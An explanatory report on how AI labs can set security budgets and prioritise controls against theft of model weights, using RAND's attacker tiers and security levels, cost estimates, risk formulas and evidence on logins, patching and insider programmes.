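# Setting security budgets and control priorities at AI labs from models of the attacker

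## Attackers, security levels and what protection costs

Security budgeting at an AI developer (a "lab") means deciding which protections to buy, how much to spend on them and which to start first. A lab has limited money and staff time, and its possible thieves range from hobbyists and disgruntled employees to criminal gangs and foreign intelligence agencies. A second login step will stop a hobbyist but barely slow an intelligence agency. A shielded, guarded building might delay the agency, but it costs far more and slows the work of the people inside. A lab therefore has to decide which attackers it intends to stop, find out what stopping them takes, and judge whether that protection is worth the money and the slower work.

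### What a thief would take

Most of this planning centres on model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained AI model. Producing them takes a lot of data, research and computing. The US research organisation RAND (2024), whose report on protecting weights supplies much of the field's vocabulary, cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A thief who copies the weights pays none of that. According to RAND, the thief then needs only the model's architecture, which may be possible to infer from the weights, and the computing power to run the model. RAND put the cost of that computing in 2024 at less than half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is about three quarters of a word).

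Model weights are files, so a thief can copy them without removing the original. The lab may not notice the theft, and it cannot take the copy back. The thief can duplicate the weights, sell them or post them online, and can run the model without the filters, monitoring and account bans that the lab applies to its customers. RAND counts at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly.

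Kimi K3 shows how large such files can be. The Chinese lab Moonshot AI published the weights of this 2.8-trillion-parameter model in July 2026 for anyone to download and modify (Lv, 2026, *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model*). iGeeksBlog's *Kimi K3's open weights are here* puts the full model at about 1.56 terabytes, which fits on a single ordinary hard drive. A laptop can't run it, but Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* page lists a commercially available Dell server as a compatible platform. A government or a well-funded gang could buy or rent that kind of hardware.

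### Five tiers of attacker

RAND ranks attack operations in five tiers of "operational capacity", OC1 to OC5. Because the tiers describe operations rather than organisations, a skilled hacker group counts as OC2 when it attacks targets at random and may count as OC3 when it concentrates on one. The table condenses the definitions. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a later RAND report on research secrets, reproduces them in full.

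| Tier | People | Time | Budget | Starting position | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One person with limited security expertise | Several days | Up to $1,000 | No infrastructure, no access | A hobbyist trying a ready-made attack on thousands of sites |
| OC2 | One broadly capable person | Several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Own tools, no access | A professional hacker looking for any company with a weak spot |
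| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals, or an insider | Several months | Up to $1 million | Major attack infrastructure but no access; an insider has access but far fewer resources | A ransomware gang; a disgruntled researcher |
| OC4 | 100 people, including spies and specialists in physical break-ins | A year | Up to $10 million | Vast infrastructure and state powers, such as intercepting communications | A routine operation by a foreign intelligence agency |
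| OC5 | 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of public knowledge | Years | Up to $1 billion | State infrastructure and access built up over decades | One of the few operations a leading state most wants to succeed |

Each tier includes the capabilities of the tiers below it. RAND placed insiders and criminal gangs together in OC3 because it judged that robust defence against either takes a similar investment, although the measures only partly overlap.

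The budgets understate what a state can do, because an intelligence agency has usually paid for its tools already and reuses them, so one more operation costs it much less than building the same capability from nothing. RAND estimates that the most capable nations can each run more than 100 OC4 operations a year. OC5 operations are rare. Policy researcher Miles Brundage's essay *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer* gives the reported cost of Stuxnet, the cyberattack on Iran's uranium enrichment plant, as around a billion dollars, which is RAND's budget ceiling for OC5.

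### The defender's terms

An attack vector is a way of getting closer to the weights, such as a software flaw, a bribed employee or a tampered device. RAND lists 38 of them and scores how feasible each one is for each tier of attacker. A zero-day is a software flaw that the maker does not know about or has not yet fixed, so keeping software up to date does not protect against it. An insider is an employee or contractor whose legitimate access could help a thief, whether by choice, under threat, or because someone else has taken over their account.

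A control is a single protective measure, whether technical, physical or organisational. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, described more than 100 controls when it raised its security standard in 2025, including a rule that two people must authorise access to model weights.

Anthropic's list also includes an early version of an egress limit, a cap on how much data can leave a protected system in a given time. Because model weights are large, a cap can make them slow to steal. A 1.56-terabyte file takes about 21 minutes to transfer over a 10-gigabit-per-second connection, but 18 days over one capped at one megabyte per second, which gives the security team more time to notice. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) describes a checking scheme that is also meant to slow covert theft, from minutes and hours to days and years.

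Confidential computing uses hardware that keeps data encrypted while in use, so even the machine's operator cannot read it. Before the chip releases its keys, it produces a signed record of the software it has loaded, which a remote party can check.

### Five levels of protection

RAND pairs each attacker tier with a security level, SL1 to SL5. The levels are cumulative.

| Level | Definition | Some of the controls RAND adds at this level |
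|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Can likely thwart amateurs (OC1) | Multifactor login, access logs, regular software updates |
| SL2 | Can likely thwart most opportunistic professionals (OC2) | Weights kept on servers only, encryption keys in a central system, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Can likely thwart criminal syndicates and insiders (OC3) | Access to weights only through copy-resistant software, an insider-threat programme, two independent layers of security |
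| SL4 | Can likely thwart most standard operations by leading state agencies (OC4) | Egress limits enforced in hardware, confidential computing, four independent layers |
| SL5 | Could plausibly be claimed to thwart most top-priority operations by the top agencies (OC5) | A completely isolated network, supervised access for everyone, eight independent layers |

RAND's "likely" is not a guarantee, and RAND attaches no probability to it. It describes its lists of controls as neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime. Any level also gives less protection against repeated attempts. If a system stopped nine out of ten operations of a certain kind, and each attempt were independent, the probability that at least one of ten attempts would succeed would be 65%. The wording for SL5 is even weaker, and the experts RAND interviewed disagreed deeply about the top of the scale. Some thought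 the SL3 controls were enough against all attackers, while others thought no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation.

In 2024 RAND judged that no lab could yet achieve SL5, and the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* confirms that current best practice at frontier labs falls short of it. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* gives more reason for optimism about one part of the problem, running finished models. It describes a data centre for this purpose alone that a builder could construct today from proven technology, but the operator would have to accept limited connectivity, fixed software and restricted physical access.

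### Four kinds of cost

RAND advises labs to bring the controls at one security level to maturity before paying for the next, because cost and effort rise steeply from level to level. It makes an exception for work that takes years to prepare.

Direct spending covers security staff, equipment, software, outside testers and buildings. At the lower security levels, a lab can buy much of this off the shelf. At the highest level, it becomes construction on a national scale. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo proposes government-owned SL5 facilities and expects them to cost tens of billions of dollars.

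Computing overhead is the processing capacity that a control uses up. Asad and Grunseid (2026) measured it for confidential computing in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*. They ran identical workloads on one machine with eight NVIDIA B200 chips, with the confidential mode on and then off. The confidential mode reduced throughput by about 1 to 3% when running finished models on a well-configured system. It reduced training throughput on all eight chips by 10 to 13%, because the chips exchange data constantly during training and the hardware has to encrypt that traffic.

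Poor configuration raised the performance penalty for running models in confidential mode to between 30 and 40%. Much of the delay came from the instructions that the main processor sends to the chip, each of which took about 12 microseconds longer. A synthetic test with about 181 instructions per step ran 2.4 times slower. Bundling the instructions into a single batch cut the slowdown to 4%.

Results on NVIDIA's older H100 chip vary. Wang, Waqas and Smith (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX*, found that the ordinary mode produced 17.7% more tokens per second than the confidential mode with a small model, and 21.1% more with a larger one. They advise reserving 15 to 25% extra capacity. Chrapek and Copik (2025), in *Confidential LLM Inference*, measured a penalty of only 4 to 8% on the same type of chip. For a lab that spends $1 billion a year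 on running its models, the difference between a 2% and a 20% overhead is $180 million, so the actual workload is worth testing before budgeting. The training figure needs the most caution, because Asad and Grunseid work for a vendor, Confidential.ai, and tested only a single machine. Their figure therefore excludes the traffic between the many machines used in a frontier training run.

Security controls reduce staff productivity, for example when employees have to wait for a second person to approve a request or do without a familiar tool because nobody has vetted its code. For research secrets, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect a minimal burden at levels 1 and 2 and noticeable constraints at level 3. Levels 4 and 5 are likely to reshape how an organisation operates, with strict travel policies and remote work only from approved locations at level 4, and on-site living quarters at level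 5. Weights are kept in fewer places than ideas, so protecting them should disrupt daily work less, but RAND's 2024 report says that SL4 for weights requires significantly more compromises on productivity and convenience than the levels below it.

Delay is the calendar time by which research results or products arrive late. A secure system's architecture can cause delay even when no employee is idle. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft from a cross-industry task force, would confine each system that handles the most sensitive weights to a single building. Any transfer too large for that system's egress limit would have to travel on encrypted physical media. The draft acknowledges that this rule might make it infeasible for labs to train one model across several distant sites.

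### Why slowing down can cost more than equipment

A lab can put the four costs into one sum:

total cost = direct spending + (overhead × computing bill) + (share of staff time lost × payroll) + (months of delay × value of a month)

A hypothetical lab spends $5 billion a year on computing and $2 billion on staff. A package of security controls costs $100 million to buy, adds 2% computing overhead ($100 million), takes 3% of staff time ($60 million) and delays the next model by one month. If the lab values a month at $500 million, the delay accounts for about two thirds of the $760 million total. If the lost staff time causes the delay, the lab should count it only once. The value of a month is by far the hardest of these numbers to estimate.

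Brundage argues that security burdens an AI company more by slowing it down than through what the company has to buy. Soon after the release of GPT-4.5 in early 2025, he judged that no company was more than a few months ahead of its closest competitor in the main area of competition, so a delay of a month or two could use up most of a lead. Restricting access to the weights means fewer people can contribute, and dividing up information means fewer people examine each research problem. Employees already complain about company phones and two-factor login, and researchers who become annoyed enough can join a nearby competitor.

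Brundage considers a control untenable for a company acting alone if it would halve the pace of research or drive researchers out. Most controls would do neither, but introducing them all at once would be disruptive, so companies tighten security gradually. Some traditional measures could destroy what they are meant to protect. For example, requiring everyone at a frontier lab to hold a government security clearance would exclude many of the non-citizens American labs depend on. The benefit of security is also uncertain and comes later, since the public may never find out if a company's weights are stolen.

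His 50% figure is only an illustration, and he offers no measurements of how much particular controls slow a lab. RAND's interviews do support his point, though. Among the SL4 and SL5 controls, the experts disagreed most about those that would seriously harm productivity, collaboration and culture. If Nevo's estimate is right, SL5 also requires enormous direct spending, on top of slowing the lab down.

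*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes the safety framework of a developer that has weighed delay in this way. The developer settled on security level 2 for models that could greatly assist cyberattacks. It expected automated defences and social adaptation to reduce the harm of a theft, and judged that higher levels, with their "costs to innovation", were probably not warranted.

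The slowdown depends heavily on what a lab protects. Brundage doubts that labs can protect most of their research ideas without slowing down too much, because a person can remember an idea and pass it on in a sentence or two. He is more optimistic about weights, because almost nobody needs direct access to them. Researchers can query a model, and even adjust it, through an interface that doesn't give them the file. RAND agrees that such interfaces can considerably ease the conflict between security and productivity. Its experts disagreed about egress limits. Some considered them incredibly useful and thought they would barely affect legitimate work, while others expected them to severely harm that work without providing real protection.

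## How a list of attackers becomes a list of controls

A lab that has decided which attackers to stop still needs to know which controls will stop them. In *Securing AI Model Weights*, the RAND report that introduced the tiers and levels, Nevo, Lahav and colleagues (2024) used their feasibility scores for the attack vectors to decide which controls belong at each level.

### Scoring 38 attack vectors

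RAND put an attack vector on its list if it found evidence that someone had used it successfully in the real world. It also accepted a vector if most of the experts who commented thought it new but likely, or if several experts told it about real cases that had never become public. The list leaves out attacks that don't help a thief reach the weights, such as poisoning a model's training data.

Each vector has a score from 1 to 5 for each tier, representing the attack's chance of success. A 1 means up to 20%, a 2 means 20 to 40%, and so on up to a 5, which means more than 80%. The scores describe a single operation, by the attackers in the tier who are best at that kind of attack, against an average tech company with only SL1 controls. If the vector consists of beating a particular defence, the experts assumed that the company has that defence. An attack counts as a success if it brings the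 thief closer to the weights, even if several steps remain.

RAND assigns each control to the lowest level whose attackers score above 1 on the vector that the control protects against. The table shows how many vectors in each category first pass that threshold at each tier, based on the scores Nevo and colleagues published.

| Category | Vectors | OC1 | OC2 | OC3 | OC4 | OC5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
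| Running unauthorised code | 4 | 2 | 1 | 1 | – | – |
| Compromising existing logins and keys | 4 | 4 | – | – | – | – |
| Undermining the access control system | 4 | – | – | 3 | 1 | – |
| Bypassing the main security system | 3 | 2 | – | 1 | – | – |
| AI-specific attacks | 5 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | – |
| Unusual access to data or networks | 3 | – | – | 2 | 1 | – |
| Unauthorised physical access | 7 | 1 | – | 2 | 3 | 1 |
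| Supply chain attacks | 3 | – | 2 | 1 | – | – |
| Human intelligence (recruiting or pressuring people) | 5 | – | – | 3 | 2 | – |
| Total | 38 | 10 | 5 | 14 | 8 | 1 |

The number of vectors grows most at OC3. A lab at SL2 has 15 to cover, and a lab moving to SL3 has 29, including bribery, extortion and theft of devices from employees' homes.

Besides applying the rule, RAND considered how controls interact and whether a second layer would hold if one failed, and it revised the lists over several rounds with the experts.

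### Three vectors, from score to control

| Vector | OC1 | OC2 | OC3 | OC4 | OC5 | Controls start at |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attacking software that lacks an available fix | 3 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 5 | SL1 |
| Bribes and cooperation | 1 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 5 | SL3 |
| Penetrating hardware security | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | SL4 |

Even an amateur has a 40 to 60% chance of making progress by exploiting unpatched software. The group behind the SamSam ransomware used flaws identified in 2010–2012 to attack systems between 2015 and 2018, and had reportedly earned $5.9 million by 2018. Nevo and colleagues therefore require patching from SL1, where the IT team has two weeks to install an update on company devices, or a month if it is difficult or risky. At SL2 the deadline falls to 7 days for personal devices and 21 days for production systems.

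The score for bribery rises from 1 to 4 at OC3, the tier that contains criminal gangs and insiders. Besides cash offers, the vector covers recruiters who pose as someone else and adapt their story to the employee's beliefs. For example, a recruiter can pitch a scheme that will supposedly slow AI down to an employee who thinks it is advancing too fast. SL3 adds a programme for detecting insider threats, and SL4 adds occasional tests of employees' integrity.

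Penetrating hardware security means extracting secrets from a tamper-resistant device after gaining physical access to it. Known techniques include freezing memory chips with liquid nitrogen to recover encryption keys and firing a laser at a transistor to make it misbehave. OC4 scores only 2 on this vector, but that is enough to include it in SL4. At that level, RAND no longer relies on software assurances or general-purpose hardware at critical points and calls for protection built into specialised hardware.

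### The vectors that only states can manage

RAND highlights eight vectors that are probably infeasible for OC1 to OC3 but feasible for OC4 or OC5:

- planting deliberate backdoors in security products or algorithms
- reconstructing weights from a model's answers to many queries
- reading secrets from side channels, such as a machine's power use or sound
- defeating electronic locks, cameras and alarms
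- penetrating hardware security
- armed break-in
- training an agent to get hired by the lab
- gaining leverage over the organisation itself, for example as an investor

By RAND's own threshold there are nine, because military takeover scores 2 for OC5. The eight are those that become feasible at OC4.

A company that plans only for criminals has little reason to defend against any of these. Vetting investors, for instance, first appears among the controls at SL4.

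"Infeasible" is a strong word for a score of 1, though, because repeated attempts add up here too. An attack with a 5% chance of success would score 1, but 20 independent attempts would have a 64% chance of succeeding at least once. A lab that expects many attempts from low-tier attackers may want some controls earlier than the rule suggests.

### Where the scores come from

RAND interviewed 32 experts. Fourteen worked at frontier AI companies, eight of them in senior security roles. The rest were six government national security specialists, six security experts from industry, four independent AI experts and two insider threat specialists. The experts gave initial estimates, commented on draft scores and discussed them in workshops. Most commented on fewer than half of the vectors, and RAND encouraged them to focus on scores they thought were wrong.

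Some experts gave ranges or remarks instead of numbers, so RAND calls each score a "center of mass" of opinion rather than an average. It disregarded opinions contradicted by known cases, such as a claim that a tier could not carry out an attack it had already carried out. The process is reasonable for such a secretive subject, but some scores may rest on only a few people's views, and a single number does not show how much those people disagreed.

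The experts largely agreed about ordinary digital attacks and about the three lower tiers. They disagreed much more about physical access, supply chains, human intelligence and the abilities of states. Side-channel attacks and access to large numbers of zero-days were especially contentious. Opinions on reconstructing weights from a model's answers ranged from very easy to obviously infeasible. Most agreed that the feasibility of AI-specific attacks was very uncertain and that insiders were a serious risk.

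The experts converged on the controls for SL1 and SL2 and disagreed more at each higher level. More important for budgeting, they agreed more about which controls belong at each level than about which ones contribute most to security. The lists can therefore help a lab find gaps, but give it limited help in choosing between two controls at the same level. The main exceptions are well-built basic security infrastructure and confidential computing, which the experts overwhelmingly supported.

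The scores also date from 2024. RAND marked seven vectors as liable to change very quickly, including social engineering (tricking people into giving access) and all five AI-specific attacks. Since then, AI has helped less skilled attackers do more. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) cites Anthropic's reports that North Korean operatives with minimal coding ability held engineering jobs at large companies, and that people with no cryptographic expertise sold ransomware. A small change in a score can move a control to a different security level. Finding and exploiting a single zero-day scores 1 for OC1 and 2 for OC2, so if AI raised the OC1 score to 2, the rule would move defences against this attack from SL2 to SL1.

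### Why strength in one category does not cover a gap in another

RAND warns that extra spending on defenses against one category of attack does not make up for a gap in another. A lab can have excellent software security and still lose its weights through a bribed employee or a forgotten copy on a less secure server. Thieves got into the US retailer Target's network through the heating and cooling system and stole the financial information of 110 million customers. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues reached the same conclusion about research secrets, which no single measure can fully protect because they can be stolen in different ways.

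Suppose a thief has a 2% chance of stealing the weights over the network and, independently, a 20% chance of stealing them through an employee. The chance that at least one route works is about 22%. Perfect network security would reduce it only to 20%, while halving the risk from employees would reduce it to about 12%. The difference matters even more if the thief can see which route is easier and choose it.

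The principle applies to separate routes, but a real operation often chains several vectors, and a control that blocks one necessary step can stop the whole chain. An egress limit, for example, can slow both a hacker and a bribed employee if both have to send the weights out through the same connection, but it won't slow a thief who carries out the disk.

### From tiers to a yearly probability

The tiers describe what an attacker can do. To set a budget, a lab also needs to know how often each tier will attack and how much a successful theft would cost. RAND leaves those judgments to each lab. It estimates how many OC4 operations a leading state can run in a year, but not how many will target a particular lab.

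If n is the number of theft attempts a tier makes in a year, and p is the probability that any one of them succeeds, the tier fails every time with probability (1 − p)^n. Multiplying these results across the tiers gives the probability that nobody succeeds. The yearly probability of at least one theft is therefore

P = 1 − (1 − p₁)^n₁ × (1 − p₂)^n₂ × … × (1 − p₅)^n₅

Here p is the probability of a complete theft from a particular lab with its current controls. RAND's scores cannot be used as p because they measure an attacker's progress toward the weights at a company with SL1 controls.

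Consider a hypothetical lab with these invented numbers:

| Tier | Attempts a year | Success rate per attempt | Probability of at least one theft by this tier |
|---|---|---|---|
| OC2 | 50 | 0.1% | 5% |
| OC3 | 5 | 2% | 10% |
| OC4 | 2 | 20% | 36% |

The probability that all 57 attempts fail is 0.951 × 0.904 × 0.64, or 0.55, so the lab has about a 45% chance of losing its weights in a year. Halving OC4's success rate to 10% lowers that chance to about 30%. Removing OC2 instead lowers it only to about 42%, even though OC2 makes 50 of the 57 attempts.

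The size of the loss can reverse the order of priorities. Suppose a gang (OC3) would post the weights online and cost the lab $4 billion, while a state (OC4) would keep them secret and cost it $500 million. OC3 succeeds 0.1 times a year on average (5 × 2%), for an expected loss of $400 million. OC4 succeeds 0.4 times a year, for an expected loss of $200 million. Halving OC3's success rate would therefore save the lab more than halving OC4's, although OC4 succeeds four times as often. This calculation slightly overstates the loss, since a second theft costs little once the weights are public.

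### What the example gets wrong

Attackers in different tiers can use the same ways into the lab, because each tier has all the capabilities of those below it, but the calculation treats each tier's ways in as separate. For example, when a Chinese state-linked group stole tens of millions of background-check records from the US government's Office of Personnel Management, it got in with a login stolen from a subcontractor. Exploiting exposed logins scores 3 even for OC1.

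Judging by the published scores, this pattern appears to be general. Nevo and colleagues give OC4 the top score of 5 on nine vectors, all of which are already feasible for OC1 or OC2. They give it only 2 or 3 on the eight vectors that first become feasible at OC4. Against a company with basic security, a state's most reliable methods are mostly ordinary ones, such as exploiting unpatched software, deceiving employees and compromising suppliers.

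Basic controls therefore help against every tier. Suppose a package of faster updates and better login security stops OC2 completely, halves OC3's success rate to 1% and cuts OC4's from 20% to 15%. The yearly probability of theft then falls from 45% to 31%, almost as much as it would if the lab only halved OC4's success rate. A lab that credited the package only with stopping OC2 would estimate a fall of 3 percentage points instead of 14, and might wrongly decide not to buy it.

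Closing one route may barely reduce a state agency's success rate if the agency can easily use another. As a lab closes the ordinary routes, those that only states can use become a larger share of the remaining risk.

The formula also assumes that attempts are independent. A 20% success rate could mean that each attempt separately has a 20% chance of success, or that there is a 20% chance the lab has a flaw every OC4 team would find. In the second case, the probability that at least one of two attempts succeeds is 20%, compared with 36% in the example. Attackers who learn from their failures raise this probability.

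The example omits OC5. Adding one OC5 attempt with a 50% chance of success would raise the yearly probability from 45% to 72%, so a lab should state openly whether it has left that tier out.

### Putting frequency and loss back in

Other industries have methods for estimating the missing numbers. The FAIR Institute's *Factor Analysis of Information Risk (FAIR) Model* (2025) defines risk as "the probable frequency and probable magnitude of future loss". An analyst starts with a specific scenario, such as a criminal gang stealing weights through a supplier, and estimates how often attackers will try and what share of attempts will cause a loss. Multiplying the two gives the frequency of losses. In the example above, the frequency is 0.05 thefts a year from OC2, 0.1 from OC3 and 0.4 from OC4, or 0.55 in total. The total is higher than the 45% chance of at least one theft because some years would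 have more than one.

The analyst then estimates the size of six forms of loss: lost productivity, response costs, replacement costs, fines and judgments, reputation damage and lost competitive advantage. For a lab whose weights are stolen, lost competitive advantage could well be the largest. These estimates can be used in formulas for how much to spend.

FAIR also separates an attacker's willingness from its ability. The probability that an attacker acts depends on how it sees the reward, the effort and the risk to itself. RAND includes willingness in its feasibility scores. Separating the two lets a lab credit controls that deter attacks, such as monitoring that makes an insider more likely to be caught, as well as controls that make attacks fail.

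Tiers distinguish the most capable attackers better than FAIR does, because FAIR rates an attacker's capability as a percentile of all attackers. Intelligence agencies are so few that OC4 and OC5 would both sit near the hundredth percentile, although RAND's budget ceiling for OC5 is 100 times that for OC4. Tiers also point to specific controls, while a FAIR analysis gives a loss estimate, and the analyst must then work out how each control would change it.

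Structuring a risk estimate with a model like FAIR doesn't improve the data behind it. *Modelling cyber risk*, an article about banks' use of FAIR, reports critics' objection that the results are still guesswork. Banks see phishing every day but large data thefts only rarely, so they have little history to estimate how often the worst events happen. Labs have even less for weight theft. Publicly known cases also underrepresent advanced state attacks, since many of the national security experts RAND consulted said the vast majority of the most advanced state attacks they knew of had never become public.

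*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) combines RAND's tiers with this kind of estimate. It models nine scenarios, from phishing by OC1 to espionage by OC5, using the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the probability of success and the damage. An attack succeeds only if every necessary step does. Following a companion paper, *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), it gives each input a range and samples repeatedly at random to produce a range of yearly losses.

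Murray and colleagues studied how much AI helps attackers in general, so their results do not give a probability of weight theft. The results do show which inputs are hardest to estimate. Nine security experts judged one scenario in two rounds, and their estimates of AI's effect varied far more for the number of attackers, the number of attempts and the amount of damage than for probabilities of success. This is partly because a probability cannot exceed 100%, while the other quantities have no such limit. The experts therefore differed most on the inputs that tiers leave out. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact figures for decisions yet.

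A lab can still use rough numbers if it checks whether changing them would change its choice. In the hypothetical lab, varying the number of OC4 attempts from zero to five moves the yearly probability of theft from 14% to 72%, so the 45% figure is unreliable. But halving OC4's success rate reduces that probability more than removing OC2 does, as long as the lab expects at least one OC4 attempt every two years. If the lab is confident that it will face at least that many attempts and the two options cost the same, it can choose to halve OC4's success rate without more precise numbers.

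## Controls against criminals and insiders

A lab can get most of its protection against OC1 to OC3 from measures that other companies already use. Chris Meserole directs the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. In *The AI Security Landscape*, his testimony to a US House subcommittee, Meserole (2026) argues that new AI capabilities do not require new security practices. Many of the controls he considers important are basic to all cybersecurity, such as access controls, continuous monitoring and hiring testers to attack the lab's own systems.

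The experts RAND interviewed broadly agree, and RAND's advice for the first three levels follows a clear order. At SL1, a lab should rely on established cloud platforms and commercial security products. At this level of investment, a system the lab builds itself is more likely to add weaknesses than to remove them. At SL2, the lab should apply basic security controls to every account, device and server, and keep all copies of the weights on a few monitored systems. SL2 does not cover insiders, whom RAND considers one of the biggest risks for a system at that level.

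At SL3, the lab assumes that an attacker already has some unexpected access. It removes software, connections and permissions that a thief could exploit, and it adds defences against its own staff. These defences also work against outsiders, because a hacker who takes over an employee's account has that employee's permissions.

Researchers have measured how well some login protections work. The case for controls specific to model weights rests mainly on expert judgement.

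### Logins and phishing

A hardware security key is a small device that an employee plugs in or taps when logging in. It signs a one-time challenge from the website, and the signature works only for that site's real address. An employee who falls for a fake login page may give away a password, but the thief can't use the key's signature on the real site. A code sent by text message is weaker because the employee can type it into the fake page. RAND calls for hardware keys for sensitive actions starting at SL2.

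Google published a study of more than 350,000 real attempts to hijack its users' accounts in 2019, *Evaluating Login Challenges as a Defense Against Account Takeover* by Doerfler, Thomas and colleagues. When a login looked suspicious, Google asked for further proof of identity, and the researchers measured how often each kind of proof stopped the attacker. Google's summary of the research gives these results:

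| Proof of identity | Automated attacks stopped | Bulk phishing stopped | Targeted attacks stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code by text message | 100% | 96% | 76% |
| Prompt on the user's phone | 100% | 99% | 90% |
| Hardware security key | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The differences are largest for targeted attacks, which matter most to a lab. The extra checks also hindered legitimate users. Of 1.2 million, 52% failed to sign in at first, although 97% soon got into their accounts.

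The perfect score for hardware keys may somewhat overstate their protection, since people who choose to use one are probably more careful than average. The study also covered ordinary Google accounts, which intelligence agencies rarely target. And a key protects only the login, so malware on a laptop can still copy the session after the employee logs in. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026), a security blogger's reading of the company's risk disclosures, lists a control that limits this problem by requiring accounts with special cloud privileges to log in again every hour.

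Training employees to recognise phishing appears to help much less. *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (Ho, Mirian and colleagues, 2025) describes a randomised trial that sent ten simulated phishing campaigns to more than 19,500 UC San Diego Health employees over eight months. Employees who clicked received either no training or one of several kinds of lesson. Training lowered the failure rate by only about 1.7 percentage points.

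The content of the message mattered far more. Fewer than 2% of recipients clicked on a link about their Outlook password, but more than 30% clicked on one about the organisation's vacation policy. Even if 99% of a 2,000-person lab resisted a message, 20 people would still click. A lab should therefore expect some clicks and spend first on controls that make them harmless. Basic training is still useful for teaching people how to report suspicious messages, though the trial did not test this.

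### Updates and approved software

Fast patching closes known flaws before attackers can exploit them with ready-made tools. Toolkits such as Metasploit let people with very little expertise check a system for many known flaws. The breach at LastPass, a password manager company, began with a flaw in a media program on an employee's personal computer. According to RAND, a fix had been available for more than two years. A lab that patches only its own servers would miss a flaw like this, so it also has to update the other devices employees use for work or keep those devices away from sensitive systems.

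The updates usually cost little, and the main expense is the staff time to test them and the need to restart machines that people are using. A lab can automate part of the work. Anthropic's policy page (Anthropic, 2026) lists plans from October 2024 that include restricting any device that falls behind on critical updates until it catches up.

Software allowlisting lets a computer run only programs the company has approved, so an attacker who gets malware onto a laptop may be unable to start it. This can help even against a zero-day, which patching cannot stop. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) calls allowlisting particularly effective in the industry's experience, but gives no figures, and claims only that allowlisting and its monitoring software block less sophisticated malware. Employees must wait for approval when they need a new program, which could be a considerable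 burden for researchers who try many tools.

### What insurance claims can tell a lab

In *Using Data to Prioritize Cybersecurity Investments*, the insurance broker Marsh McLennan (2023) compared the controls that companies reported with the incidents they later claimed for. Companies that used automated tools to lock down the settings of their servers and devices were about six times less likely to have had an incident than those that did not. Companies that patched severe flaws within seven days were about half as likely to have had one, but only 24% of companies did so. Companies that used multifactor login were 1.4 times less likely to have had an incident, but only if they applied it to all remote access, administrator accounts and sensitive data.

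These figures support RAND's advice to apply the basics everywhere, but they do not show that a lab would cut its own risk sixfold by locking down its settings. A company that does this well probably also has a larger security team, newer equipment and more attentive managers, any of which could explain part of the difference. The companies also describe their own controls when applying for insurance, so they have a reason to exaggerate.

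Claims data are fair evidence about criminals who extort money but poor evidence about weight theft, because companies claim only for losses they notice, such as those from ransomware and fraudulent payments. A spy or insider who copies the weights and leaves everything running may never appear in the data. Better monitoring can even make a company look worse, because it reveals incidents that other companies miss.

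### Fewer copies and narrower access

Central weight storage keeps the weights on a small number of dedicated systems, so each further control has fewer places to protect. It removes forgotten copies on researchers' machines and test servers, which an attacker could take without getting past the main defences. RAND calls it a prerequisite for many other controls, since a lab cannot monitor access to copies it does not know about. The lab has to find and delete stray copies, move work onto the approved systems and keep checking for new copies.

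The weights are safer still behind a narrow software interface, which lets researchers use a model without giving them the file. This blocks the easiest theft by an insider, copying the file with an ordinary command. RAND wants the interface's code to offer only simple forms of access and to include as little outside software as possible, since every extra function could contain a flaw.

Building such an interface takes engineers' time, and a researcher with an unusual experiment may have to wait for them to add a new function. A thief could also try to reconstruct a model from its answers, so SL3 limits how many queries one set of credentials can make.

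RAND's experts disagreed particularly about how many people should be allowed to access the weights directly. Some insisted that weights cannot be secure unless a lab cuts the number aggressively, for example to the low tens. Others thought such a cut unnecessary, infeasible or unjustified.

Suppose each person with access independently has a 0.1% chance per year of stealing the weights or losing control of their account to a thief. With two-person authorisation, a theft requires two compromised people in the same year.

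| People with access | Yearly probability if one person is enough | Yearly probability if two are needed |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 39% | 9% |
| 30 | 3% | 0.04% |

The 0.1% figure is invented, but the pattern holds for other small probabilities. Cutting the group to 30 reduces the risk more than the two-person rule does, and doing both reduces it far more than either alone. A lab that cannot shrink the group can still reduce its risk a lot with the two-person rule.

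The rule works only if the second person checks the request. If approvers approve half of the dishonest requests, the 9% rises to 24%. Two friends may also approve each other's requests without checking them, and a recruiter who knows the rule can look for such a pair. Anthropic makes careless approval somewhat harder by requiring employees to log in with a hardware key and give a reason for each request, and by making the permission expire automatically. The rule costs little money, but urgent work may have to wait for an approver.

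Interfaces that let people use a model without copying its weights narrow the dispute considerably. If 500 people can use a model but only 30 can copy its weights, the lower row of the table is the relevant one for direct theft. Brundage points out that few researchers need the weights file itself, so a lab can probably reduce direct access a lot before it slows research much. How far it can go depends on how well the interface handles the work people do.

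### Watching insiders, including AI agents

An insider programme looks for signs that an employee might steal or is already stealing. At SL3, RAND combines it with automatic alerts for unusual access, a channel for reporting concerns and testers who pose as malicious employees. Employees are also told that the lab monitors their interactions with the weights, which may deter some from trying to steal them.

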